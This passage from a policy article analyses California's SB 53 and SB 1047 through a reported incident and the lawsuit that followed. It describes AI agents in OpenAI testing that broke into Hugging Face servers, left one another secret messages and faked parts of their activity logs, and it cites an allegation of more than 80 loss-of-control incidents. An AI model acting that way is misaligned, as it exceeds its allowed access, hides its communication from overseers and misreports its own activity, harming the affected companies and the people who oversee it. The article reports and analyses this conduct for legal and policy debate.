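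The fourth kind is a closer fit. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading is doubtful because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported in a review that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

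The emergency office has a better argument on the final condition, because breaking into one company's servers may not show a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Still, the case was arguable, and SB 53 lets the developer decide first.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It probably would have been easier to cover, because the bill's definition included dangerous autonomous behaviour without requiring an injury. But the developer would have had to report the incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 1047's yearly audits might also have helped. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed to examine just 18 days of activity and not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

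The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the emergency office does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

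### Complaints and enforcement

The first prominent complaint that a company had broken its own framework came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first launch that the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place, which would violate SB 53.

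According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model.

The dispute shows a weakness in making a company's own document the legal standard, because the company that wrote the ambiguous sentence is also the first to interpret it. A court would not have to accept that interpretation, and it might also ask whether the clarification was a material change, which OpenAI would have had to publish and justify. No court appears to have considered either point, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have brought a case over the model.

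Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had demanded evidence from OpenAI. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the law against interfering with rights that a community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

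In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

Neither news report mentions SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so a breach of SB 53 could support the case. But Bonta seeks that older law's penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants orders making OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, and those orders matter more than the penalty.

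Attorney General Bonta is partly asking a court to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which SB 53 does not settle. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of testing models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". SB 1047's duty of care would have put the question of adequacy before a judge directly. Bonta has to raise it through nuisance law, which courts developed long before AI.

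Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". In November Newsom's administration published recommendations that would restore much of what he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during training and after release, wider incident reporting and shutdown plans. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power that SB 1047 had left to the courts. These proposals are not law, but Newsom has signed two bills that prepare for outside checks, SB 813 on independent organisations that assess AI systems and AB 1405 on a state registry of AI auditors.
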